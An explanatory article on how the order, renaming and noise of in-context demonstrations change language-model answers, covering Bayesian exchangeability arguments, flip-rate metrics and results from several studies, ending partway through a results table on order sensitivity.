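# Example order and label noise as tests of consistency in AI assistants

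## How examples in a prompt shape a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models further trained to follow requests. People steer them with a prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. A prompt can describe a task and also include *demonstrations*, worked examples that each pair an input with the output it should get.

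Demonstrations are often a good way to show a model what someone wants, but they also have unintended effects. Rearranging the same few demonstrations can change the model's answer. To test for consistency, researchers reorder the demonstrations, rename the possible answers or put in wrong ones (label noise), and check whether the model still gives the same answer to a new case. Reordering should usually leave the answer unchanged, because the order usually carries no information about the task. A run of unexpected answers may justify a different answer, because the user may be showing the model an unusual rule.

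### From the next word to a label

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a high probability and "of" a low one. More precisely, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. It can pick the most probable token or draw one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

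Classifying texts requires little beyond next-word prediction. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) give the example of a prompt that ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". To classify the sentence, one compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The output word attached to an input in such a task is its *label*.

Here is a small prompt of the same type, with four demonstrations and a fifth review that still needs a label:

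```
Review: A warm, funny film with a perfect ending.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The cast is superb and the story never drags.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Loud, confused and far too long.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The plot is thin, but I left the cinema smiling.
Sentiment:
```

The last review is the *query*, the new input the model must answer. Most readers would call it positive, but it is somewhat ambiguous.

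Suppose first that the prompt contains only the query and the word "Sentiment:". The answer a model gives without demonstrations is its *zero-shot answer*. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the choice as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} P(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the query and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of allowed labels. In words: look only at the allowed labels and take the most probable one. With $k$ demonstrations in front of the query, the choice becomes

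$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

The formula has lasted. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) still uses essentially the same one. Only the text before the blank differs between the two cases, and some invented but plausible numbers show what that can do to the film query:

| Prompt | "positive" | "negative" | all other words | "positive" as a share of the two labels |
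| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query alone | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Four demonstrations, then the query | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Both rows give "positive" if one compares only the two labels, but most of the change between them is in the column for all other words. Without demonstrations, the most likely next word might well be "mixed" or "bittersweet", which a program that reads the model's free text would count as a failure. So results depend partly on how an experimenter reads the answer. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) let the model produce one token, allow only valid labels, and set the temperature to zero, so that a different answer reflects a different prompt rather than random sampling.

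A model that adapts to a task this way is doing *in-context learning*. Jurafsky and Martin reserve the term for learning that happens during prompting and doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Only the text and the network's temporary internal activity change, and whatever the model learned is lost when the conversation ends. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two loops. A slow outer loop adjusts the weights over a huge range of tasks, and a fast inner loop fits the model to the task at hand entirely within the prompt. The paper traces this account to the work on OpenAI's GPT-3, which in some cases performed nearly as well as models with task-specific training when given only examples in its prompt.

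### What a demonstration conveys

Min and colleagues tested the natural assumption that demonstrations like the four film reviews teach the model which reviews are positive. They separated four things that a set of demonstrations conveys and built altered prompts to measure the effect of each.

| What the demonstrations convey | In the film prompt | How Min and colleagues altered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
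| The set of allowed labels | "positive" and "negative", but not "mixed" | Random English words in place of the labels |
| The format | A review, then a one-word verdict | Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs |
| The kind of input to expect | Short English film reviews | Random sentences from an unrelated collection of text |
| The rule linking input to label | Praise gets "positive", complaint gets "negative" | Labels drawn at random from the allowed set |

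The detailed comparisons covered nine datasets and two models, each under two scoring methods. Unrelated inputs lowered performance by 3 to 16 percentage points in three of the four combinations. Assigning the task's own labels at random did surprisingly little harm, but using random words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points under the "direct" method, which scores each label given the input, as in the formulas above. The drop was only 0 to 2 points under the "channel" method, which scores the input given each label, probably because the model never has to produce the label. Removing the pairing of inputs and labels left performance close to or below its level with no demonstrations.

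These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and neither was a modern assistant. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a related question in four models trained to follow instructions, including versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They sorted the answers into three groups: those outside the allowed set (such as "neutral" when the only options are positive and negative), those inside the set but in a wording the scoring program misses, and those inside the set and properly worded. They used these groups to split the gain from demonstrations into three parts. The label space gain comes from answers that move into the allowed set, the format gain from answers that take on the expected wording, and the discrimination gain from properly worded answers that change from wrong to right, minus those that change from right to wrong.

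With five randomly chosen demonstrations, label space and format helped on all nine classification datasets, but the effect on discrimination was erratic. Demonstrations corrected many answers and spoiled a comparable number, and on every dataset at least one model got worse at telling the classes apart. For most of the models, a detailed instruction that listed the allowed labels did about as well as demonstrations, and adding demonstrations to that instruction helped little. Choosing demonstrations that resembled the query, however, improved discrimination markedly. The invented numbers for the film query follow the pattern for random demonstrations, with a large shift of probability onto the two labels and a small shift between them.

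How much demonstrations can still add in newer models depends on the task. Qiu and colleagues tested fifteen instruction-trained models on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. Eight of them scored 100% without demonstrations. The weakest, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, rose from 90.0% to 96.8% with 32 demonstrations. On hard logic puzzles, eight demonstrations with written-out reasoning raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 58.3% to 75.0%, but Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters fell from 87.3% to 85.9%. Demonstrations can therefore do more than set the answer's format, though a strong model facing a familiar task seems to need them mainly to identify the task.

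That is also how much of the theory treats them. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was". "German" is a fine continuation and so is "physicist". Put a few other scientists in front, each with a profession, and the ambiguity disappears. The demonstrations act as evidence about a hidden task, and the model's answer averages over the tasks that remain plausible. In a discrete version of the formula that Qiu and colleagues use,

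$$P(y \mid D, x) \approx \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, q(h \mid D)$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is a hypothesis about the task, and $q(h \mid D)$ is the weight that hypothesis gets after the demonstrations.

The labels in the film prompt have at least two possible meanings. They could record the reviewer's overall verdict or only the quality of the story. Suppose the query is positive with probability 0.9 on the overall reading and 0.1 on the story reading. If the overall reading has weight 0.75, the probability of "positive" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A fifth demonstration could then be added: "A silly story, and I would happily see it again." Labeling it "positive" might raise the weight of the overall reading to 0.95 and the probability of "positive" to 0.86. Labeling it "negative" might lower them to 0.15 and 0.22, and the model would switch its answer to "negative".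 That switch is sensible if the user is grading stories, but a mistake if the user mistyped the label.

Qiu and colleagues call their formula an explanatory abstraction, not a full account of the mechanism, which seems right. The formula also doesn't explain where the hypotheses come from. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reviews earlier work that distinguishes recognising a task the model already knows, which it can do even when the labels are wrong, from learning a link between inputs and labels that it didn't learn in training. Classifying sentiment is among the most familiar tasks, so the film prompt as it stands requires almost entirely recognition.

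### Base models and assistants

The early experiments mostly used *base models*, which have had only the first stage of training, predicting the next token across billions of words of text. A base model continues a text, even when the continuation doesn't help the user. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early GPT models in which the model followed a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. The film prompt works well with a base model because the natural continuation is the answer.

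Developers make an *instruction-tuned* model by further training a base model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. Today's assistants then usually go through two more stages, one that uses comparisons between better and worse responses and one that rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check. Demonstrations are often the clearest way to show a base model the task. An assistant can also follow a plain description of the task ("Label each review positive or negative"), so its prompt may combine demonstrations with instructions that repeat, add to or contradict them.

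It isn't settled whether base or instruction-tuned models benefit more from demonstrations. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen at detecting illicit promotion, with 32 demonstrations each. The tuned versions did consistently better and kept more closely to the permitted labels. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found more mixed results in school mathematics and medical calculation. With one worked demonstration, most of the base models beat their tuned counterparts on the medical problems. The paper concludes that both kinds of model benefit from demonstrations, but its figures for five base models on the two benchmarks show gains in five of ten comparisons and losses in the other five. A tuned model's tendency to keep to the permitted answers helps much more in labelling, where there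 are only two, than in calculation.

### Where demonstrations appear today

Developers still write examples by hand. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, recommends three to five examples, with tags to separate them from the instructions. It also recommends that the examples resemble the real use and vary enough that Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns", which implies that accidental patterns can steer even strong assistants. The examples can include reasoning as well as answers, and according to the guide, Claude can be expected to adopt that style in its own reasoning.

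The four film reviews could reach an assistant by several routes. A company that sorts customer reviews might put them in the system prompt, which is text from the developer that the software silently places before anything the user types. A user might paste them into a message. They might also appear as earlier turns of the conversation, with each review as a user's message and each label as the assistant's reply. Developers can write these turns themselves, including replies the model never gave. (Since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic no longer lets developers write the start of the model's next reply, but invented replies earlier in the conversation still work.) Real earlier turns can have a similar effect, since the model reads its own past answers as part of the same text. Some systems pick demonstrations automatically by scoring stored labelled cases for similarity to the query and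 inserting the top few, so nobody chooses their order and perhaps nobody has checked their labels.

The surrounding text varies too. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) splits it into a pattern that lays out the input, a "verbalizer" that turns each class into a word, and an optional instruction. For the class of favourable reviews, the verbalizer could use "positive" or "good", or it could use "A" if the demonstrations make its meaning clear.

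### Why demonstrations suit tests of consistency

An experimenter can change one part of a prompt like the film example and keep the rest fixed. The four demonstrations can be arranged in 24 orders without changing their content. The labels can be renamed "good" and "bad", or one of the four can be made wrong. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, edited the reviews in their demonstrations and kept the instruction, label names, order and query fixed. When an edit changed a review's sentiment, they updated its label so that every demonstration stayed correct. As a control, they replaced reviews with neutral facts about the world, to separate the effect of their edits from the effect of disturbing the prompt in general.

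The experimenter also knows the right answers, because people labelled the queries beforehand, and can therefore check whether a model's consistent answers are correct. Open-ended requests don't allow this check. If an assistant writes two different summaries of a report after someone shuffles the examples, both may be fine, and someone has to judge whether they count as "the same answer".

Many current assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of a label depends on text that can differ each time. Qiu and colleagues switched this reasoning off in the Qwen3.5 models where the software allowed it, which makes the measurement cleaner but the assistant less typical. Accuracy on the film review task also has little room to show what a demonstration adds, because eight of the fifteen models label every review correctly without one. If an alteration lowers the probability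 of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.70, the score stays the same, and the effect can be detected only by looking at the label probabilities or using a harder set of queries.

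## When a change to the prompt should leave the answer alone

Counting changed answers isn't enough to distinguish a fault from a sensible reaction to what the user has shown. Anyone testing consistency therefore has to specify beforehand how each change to the prompt should affect the answer, if at all.

### Invariance, equivariance and responsiveness

Write $f(p)$ for the answer a model gives to a prompt $p$, which contains the demonstrations and the query, and $g$ for a change to the prompt. *Invariance* means that the answer stays the same:

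$$f(g(p)) = f(p)$$

If the example review praising the cast moves from third place to first, a model that is invariant to example order still gives "positive" for the film with the thin plot.

*Equivariance* means that the answer changes exactly as the prompt did:

$$f(g(p)) = g(f(p))$$

Here $g$ might replace "positive" with "good" and "negative" with "bad" wherever the words serve as labels. An answer of "positive" should then become "good". Invariance would be a mistake, because the prompt no longer allows "positive".

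*Responsiveness* means that the answer changes when the prompt gives new information about what the user wants or what is true. If a new prompt $p'$ adds information that favours label $y$, then at the least

$$P(y \mid p') > P(y \mid p)$$

and with enough information the answer itself becomes $y$. In the previous section, labelling a fifth film review "negative" had this effect, because it suggested that the user was grading stories. The inequality fixes only a direction. How far the probability should move depends on how strong the new evidence is.

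The first two formulas apply to the answer, but they can also be applied to the probabilities behind it. This makes the test stricter, because it also detects shifts too small to change the answer.

Much of this way of testing comes from CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the right answer and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction and checks that it does. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment system changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. When they added a negative phrase such as "You are lame.", the system's score became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Neither test needs labeled tweets,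 because each compares two predictions with each other. But as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) notes in applying CheckList to in-context learning, this comparison doesn't show whether either prediction is correct.

CheckList also describes a model that gets its invariances backwards. A version of the language model RoBERTa had to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. It failed every time on pairs like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", where the order of the names makes no difference. It also failed every time on pairs like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", where the order changes the meaning.

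### Which changes carry information

Most cases can be decided by asking whether the change carries any information about the task, the facts or the user's wishes. If it carries none, the assistant should ignore it. This test gives the following results for the film prompt.

| Change | In the film prompt | What the answer should do | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering demonstrations | The third review moves to the top | Stay the same (invariance) | Nothing suggests that the user chose the order to convey something |
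| Renaming labels | "Positive" and "negative" become "good" and "bad" | Come back under the new name (equivariance) | The two classes are the same as before |
| Swapping labels | Praise gets "negative" and complaint gets "positive", every time | Follow the swap once the demonstrations make it clear (responsiveness) | A fixed rule may be what the user wants |
| Random errors | One complaint among many carries the label "positive" | Usually stay the same, with somewhat less confidence | The error follows no rule, and the other labels outweigh it |
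| An irrelevant demonstration | "Water boils at 100 degrees at sea level" with the label "true" | Stay the same (invariance) | A fact about water says nothing about films |

These judgments hold by default, but a few words in the prompt can change them. If the user writes "my standards changed halfway through", the later reviews deserve more weight, and shuffling the reviews loses information. The same applies to dated records and to lists in which one demonstration corrects an earlier one. A test of invariance to order therefore needs prompts that give no sign that the order matters.

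Renaming the labels can also turn into a change of task. "Good" means nearly the same as "positive", but whether a film is "worth the ticket price" is a different question. Swapping the labels is formally a renaming that reuses the same two words, so the equivariance formula describes the right answer once the user's rule is clear. Swaps are still difficult because "positive" already has a meaning, which the demonstrations have to outweigh. Random errors are harder still, because a model given only four labels often has too little evidence to distinguish a mistake from part of a rule.

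### Why the order of examples shouldn't matter

The previous section described demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task. That view gives a stronger reason than common sense for why reordering them should not change the answer.

1. The demonstrations $D$ affect the ideal prediction only through $q(h \mid D)$, the weight they give to each hypothesis $h$ about the task.
2. The weights follow Bayes' rule. Each is proportional to how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, $\pi(h)$, times how probable it makes the demonstrations, $P(D \mid h)$.
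3. The demonstrations are *exchangeable* under each hypothesis, which means that every order of the same demonstrations is equally probable. The simplest way for this to hold is that each one is an independent draw, so that

$$P(D \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_i, y_i \mid h)$$

A product is the same in any order. The weights are therefore the same in any order, and so is the prediction.

Suppose the film labels could describe either the overall verdict or the quality of the story, and the two readings start at even odds. One review is three times as probable on the overall reading as on the story reading, and another is half as probable. In either order, the odds become 3 × ½ = 1.5 to 1 for the overall reading, which gives it a weight of 0.6.

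Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that the converse also holds. A theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that anything that treats an unlimited sequence of observations as exchangeable must, under mild conditions, predict as if the observations were independent draws governed by some hidden quantity. So, at least for data of this kind, a model is in effect doing Bayesian inference if and only if it treats demonstrations as exchangeable.

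The third premise is the most questionable. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives the order result as a corollary and says it may fail when someone chooses later inputs based on earlier results, or when the rule drifts from one demonstration to the next. Falck and colleagues remark that many influential studies assume independent demonstrations, often without saying so. The assumption seems fine for four reviews that a developer picked from a pile, but it is less safe for the earlier turns of a conversation, because what a user asks next depends on what the assistant just said.

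There is some evidence that a model can learn to ignore the order of examples when it is irrelevant and use it when it matters. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments from a transcript of their earlier choices. In one experiment, participants picked the odd one out of three objects, and each trio was unrelated to the last. In another, they chose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. The predictions barely changed in the first experiment but changed a good deal in the second.

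That is the right pattern, but it comes from only one experiment of each kind, and the second result may not show real responsiveness. The real procedure could never have produced the shuffled sequence of offers, so a model could change its predictions simply because the transcript had become strange. To show real responsiveness, an experiment would also need to show that the predictions moved in the right direction.

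### Do models treat examples as exchangeable?

Falck and colleagues tested this through a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Their illustration is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported results. A company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 one by one, feeding each invented patient back into the prompt. Before it starts, the model gives some probability that the next patient recovers. The invented patients contain no new facts about the drug, so on average the probability for the last patient should equal the probability for the next one. In symbols, for all $n$ and $k$,

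$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n)$$

where $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are the observed results and the later ones come from the model itself. If the average drifts, the model has created knowledge out of nothing. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

They ran the test on synthetic data from known sources: strings of zeros and ones, numbers from a bell curve, and short texts pairing a symptom with a disease. The models were Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tests, GPT-4. Each model continued the data many times. The researchers checked whether the average of the continuations drifted and whether later changes correlated with earlier values. They compared both results with the range a Bayesian model would produce.

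With 50 zeros and ones in the prompt, most models stayed within that range for 25 further values, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further values, models left it more often. On the bell-curve data, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the symptom texts. Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They kept the continuations short because a small chance of error at each step adds up, so failure over a long run would have revealed little.

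The conclusion is sound but limited, because the test doesn't shuffle any demonstrations, and either drift or order sensitivity can occur without the other. A forecaster might start at 0.5 and move a fifth of the way towards each outcome. A yes and then a no would take the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.48, while a no and then a yes would take it from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.52. This forecaster depends on order, yet passes the martingale test, since the upward and downward moves cancel on average when the outcomes follow the forecasts. A model that ignored order would fail the test if its forecast rose by 0.1 once the prompt held more than 50 results, whatever they were.

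*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) lists two separate conditions among those necessary for exchangeability. Predictions must not depend on the order of the context, and adding model-generated data must not change them on average. Falck and colleagues found failures mainly of the second condition. Those failures rule out exact exchangeability, but only shuffling real demonstrations can show how much their order matters.

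The drift may also be milder in ordinary use. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They also found that reducing the drift didn't always bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

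### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, replied that a model can violate exchangeability and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. The paper's first version attributed the violation to positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the text. It argued that the violation shrinks as examples accumulate and that the predictions are close to Bayesian when averaged over example orders. A later, more careful revision accepts that language models are not exactly exchangeable and asks how much this matters.

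The revision first separates reorderings that preserve the task from those that change it. Chlon and colleagues altered only the position signals in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, leaving its weights and the text unchanged. They restarted the position count at the start of each demonstration, so the words within a demonstration kept their order but the model lost most of its information about which demonstration came first. They tested this on two tasks, with 64 items and 16 orders each.

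| Task | Variance across orders, normal | Variance, positions restarted | Log loss, normal | Log loss, positions restarted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the next value, order irrelevant | 0.0051 | 0.0002 | 0.616 | 0.636 |
| The first demonstration matters | 0.0022 | 0.0105 | 0.124 | 0.660 |

In the first task, the restart cut the variance across orders by a factor of about 21, but the loss went up slightly, probably because the model hadn't been trained on positions numbered this way. In the second task, the restart wrecked the predictions, because the correct answer depended on which demonstration came first. The model's sensitivity to order is therefore a nuisance in some prompts but necessary in others.

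The last two columns show log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss is 0 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gave a probability of 0.5. The loss grows without limit as this probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

For reorderings that preserve the task, Chlon and colleagues prove an identity that gives order sensitivity a price. Let $b$ be the ideal Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the demonstrations come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of those predictions over all admissible orders. Then

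$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

$$J = \sum_y b(y)\,\bigl[\log \bar q(y) - \mathbb{E}_g \log q^g(y)\bigr] \ge 0$$

$\mathbb{E}_g$ is an average over orders. $\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when $b$ is correct. So the left side is the average excess loss of a model that reads the demonstrations in one arbitrary order. The right side splits this into the excess that would remain after averaging over orders and a part $J$ that comes only from having to pick one. Adding and subtracting $\log \bar q(y)$ inside the divergence gives the two terms. $J$ can't be negative because the logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

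Suppose the film query is in fact positive, and the model gives "positive" 0.9 under one order and 0.5 under another.

| Prediction | Probability of "positive" | Log loss in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First order | 0.9 | 0.152 |
| Second order | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| Mean loss of the two orders | | 0.576 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.7 | 0.515 |

Using one order chosen at random gives a loss 0.061 bits higher than averaging the two. The first order alone does better than the average, but nobody can know that in advance. This gap also depends on how uncertain the case really is. If the ideal prediction is 0.7, the answer is "negative" three times in ten, and the first order gave that answer a probability of only 0.1. Weighting both outcomes by their probabilities raises $J$ to about 0.170 bits.

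A companion result shows that a model whose predictions vary widely between orders can't stay close to the ideal prediction. The average excess loss, in natural-logarithm units, is at least half the mean squared distance between the predictions for two randomly drawn orders. The distance is total variation, which with two labels is the difference in the probability of "positive", here 0.4. The two draws are the same order half the time, so the mean squared distance is half of 0.4², or 0.08. The excess loss is therefore at least 0.04 units, or 0.058 bits, whatever the ideal prediction is.

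In the experiments, averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples often reduced log loss only slightly. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, averaging over 16 orders of eight demonstrations lowered Qwen2.5's log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212. On multiple-choice questions made from school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders lowered it from 1.542 to 1.495, and accuracy stayed near 43%. The largest reduction came on questions that a model had to answer from between 3 and 60 unordered passages. It was about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5 but only 0.014 for Llama 3.1.

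Chlon and colleagues and Falck and colleagues don't really contradict each other. Both hold that language models are not exactly Bayesian, and the reply adds that on some tasks the shortfall does little harm. Two other papers also stop short of requiring order invariance everywhere. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) limits its guarantees to evidence whose order is meant not to matter. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) gives up order invariance to save computation in models that predict from a growing stream of data. It argues that enforcing order invariance there would constrain the design without necessarily making predictions more rational.

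The order of the examples can change individual answers even when its average effect is small. In the MMLU experiment, the averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and for 40 of those at least one order ranked the right answer first. So at least 40 of the 1,200 answers depended on the order, even though averaging across orders barely improved the predictions. This hardly matters for a benchmark score, but it matters more if each question is a separate person's loan application.

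### Measuring consistency

Most studies report accuracy under several orders and give the *spread*, either the gap between the best and worst orders or a standard deviation. Others report only the accuracy under the worst order. Both can completely miss changes in individual answers. For example, a model might answer 100 yes-or-no queries under two orders, getting queries 1 to 20 wrong under the first and queries 21 to 40 wrong under the second. Its accuracy is 80% under both orders, so the spread is zero. But its answers to the first 40 queries all differ between the orders, because each is right under one and wrong under the other.

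The *flip rate*, the share of queries whose answer changes, catches this. Here are four imaginary models on the same 100 queries, half of which have the answer "yes":

| Model | Accuracy, order 1 | Accuracy, order 2 | Spread | Flip rate | Right under both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same 20 errors each time | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| Different errors each time | 80% | 80% | 0 | 40% | 60% |
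| 10 errors, then 20 more | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 20% | 70% |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 50% |

An answer that flips between orders must be wrong in at least one of them, so over $K$ orders with average accuracy $A$, the flip rate can't exceed $\min(1, K(1-A))$. For two orders with 80% accuracy, the cap is 40%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies the order of answer options in multiple-choice tests, uses this cap to check whether accurate models flip less only because their cap is lower. It found that they flip less even where the cap imposes no limit. Within one task, though, accuracy is a poor guide to flip rate. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tried many prompts with Llama 3 70B on a medical records task and found that prompts of similar accuracy could have very different flip rates when reworded.

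Larger models also show hidden disagreement. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 as a judge of other models' replies, using default instructions and seven alternatives. Some setups gave similar overall scores but differed substantially on individual prompts. The verdict stayed the same under all seven alternatives for 162 of the 496 prompts, and changed under every one for 30. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports the same pattern for irrelevant text in the prompt. It also randomly split its measurements in half and checked whether the same questions were affected in both halves. For GPT-5.5, the correlation was 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.35 on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Chance alone would give a correlation near zero, so part of the effect is specific to particular questions.

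Flip rates can mislead because papers define them differently. *Maya a1* (2026) counts a query as flipped if any of several orders changes the answer, whereas *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compares each new order with the original and measures the share of comparisons in which the answer differs. If every reordering had an independent 10% chance of changing an answer, four reorderings would give a flip rate of 34% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

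Some models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* tested this by repeating questions to several closed models with the options in the same order. Reordering the options changed the answers about as often as repeating the question did, and only gpt-6-luna showed a clear additional effect of order. Without this baseline, a flip rate attributed to order may be partly or entirely due to randomness.

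The third is ambiguity. If the right probability for a query is close to 0.5, a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full flip, and *Maya a1* warns that the flip rate on such items has a floor above zero. Total variation helps because it counts that shift as only 0.02. The two measures can also rank results differently. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* reordered the options for Laya, a model built to choose among listed answers. On one collection of user requests, 61.7% of the answers flipped and the mean total variation was 0.554. On another, 76.7% flipped, but the mean total variation was only 0.450.

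The worst-case score is useful when one bad order does real harm, but it depends on how many orders one tries. Eight demonstrations have 40,320 orders, so the worst order in a sample is only a rough guide to the worst possible order. Chance also lowers the worst-case score, even when order has no effect. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each of 100 queries correctly under each order, the lowest score among 24 orders would typically be about 72%.

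Measuring a model's stability doesn't show whether the model is good. The always-"yes" model in the table is perfectly invariant but useless, and it would ignore even demonstrations that showed what the user wanted. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives a similar example. It asked several models about social stereotypes and swapped the two answer options. The model Jev changed its choice on only 1% of questions, because it almost always declined to choose. Declining may well be right for many questions about stereotypes, but the low rate of change isn't evidence of that. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, partly addresses this problem by adding simple cases with known answers to its invariance and directional tests. The always-"yes" model would pass every invariance test but fail half of the simple cases.

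## The order of the examples

The four film reviews used as demonstrations so far can appear in 24 orders. No order adds information about the task, so by the argument in the previous section, all 24 should lead to the same answers. In 2021, two research groups tried every order of the examples in prompts this small on the language models of the time. They found that the order alone could determine whether a model did nearly as well as a specially trained system or no better than random guessing.

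### The first experiments

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew ten sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, the film-review collection, and tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on every order of each set. Reordering the demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The order mattered about as much as the choice of reviews, and sometimes more.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues ran a similar test on models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on SST-2 and others around 50%. Larger models' accuracy varied less with order on some tasks, but not all. For the full GPT-3, the standard deviation across orders was only 0.6 percentage points on SST-2, but 7.3 points on Subj, where the model must tell subjective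 sentences from objective ones. In the GPT-2 models, adding examples raised accuracy but left large differences between orders.

The good orders also had nothing obvious in common. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. When Lu and colleagues ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05. Simple patterns, such as alternating positive and negative examples, didn't carry over between models either.

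Zhao and colleagues traced part of the problem to *recency*, the model's tendency to favor answers that appear in the last demonstrations. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, the smaller GPT-3 answered "Negative" to nearly 90% of the queries, although half of them were positive. When completing facts, the model also repeated the answers from the first two of four demonstrations about 8 percentage points too often, and those from the third and fourth 14 and 16 points too often. Lu and colleagues likewise found that most bad orders made a model give one label far too often. Correcting that preference raised accuracy a lot, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

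### How much order matters in newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of choosing different ones in *Order Matters*. They took ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten orders and scored every combination on 500 test questions. To make the orders comparable across sets, they sorted each set alphabetically (by label and then by text in classification tasks) before applying the same ten rearrangements. They measured sensitivity to order by the standard deviation across orders, and sensitivity to the choice of demonstrations by the standard deviation across sets.

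Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy varied by 0.020 across orders and 0.023 across sets, or about two percentage points each.

| Model | Across orders | Across sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.0223 | 0.0245 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0119 | 0.0155 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.0157 | 0.0262 |
| DeepSeek Distill, 1.5 billion | 0.0362 | 0.0364 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.0234 | 0.0198 |

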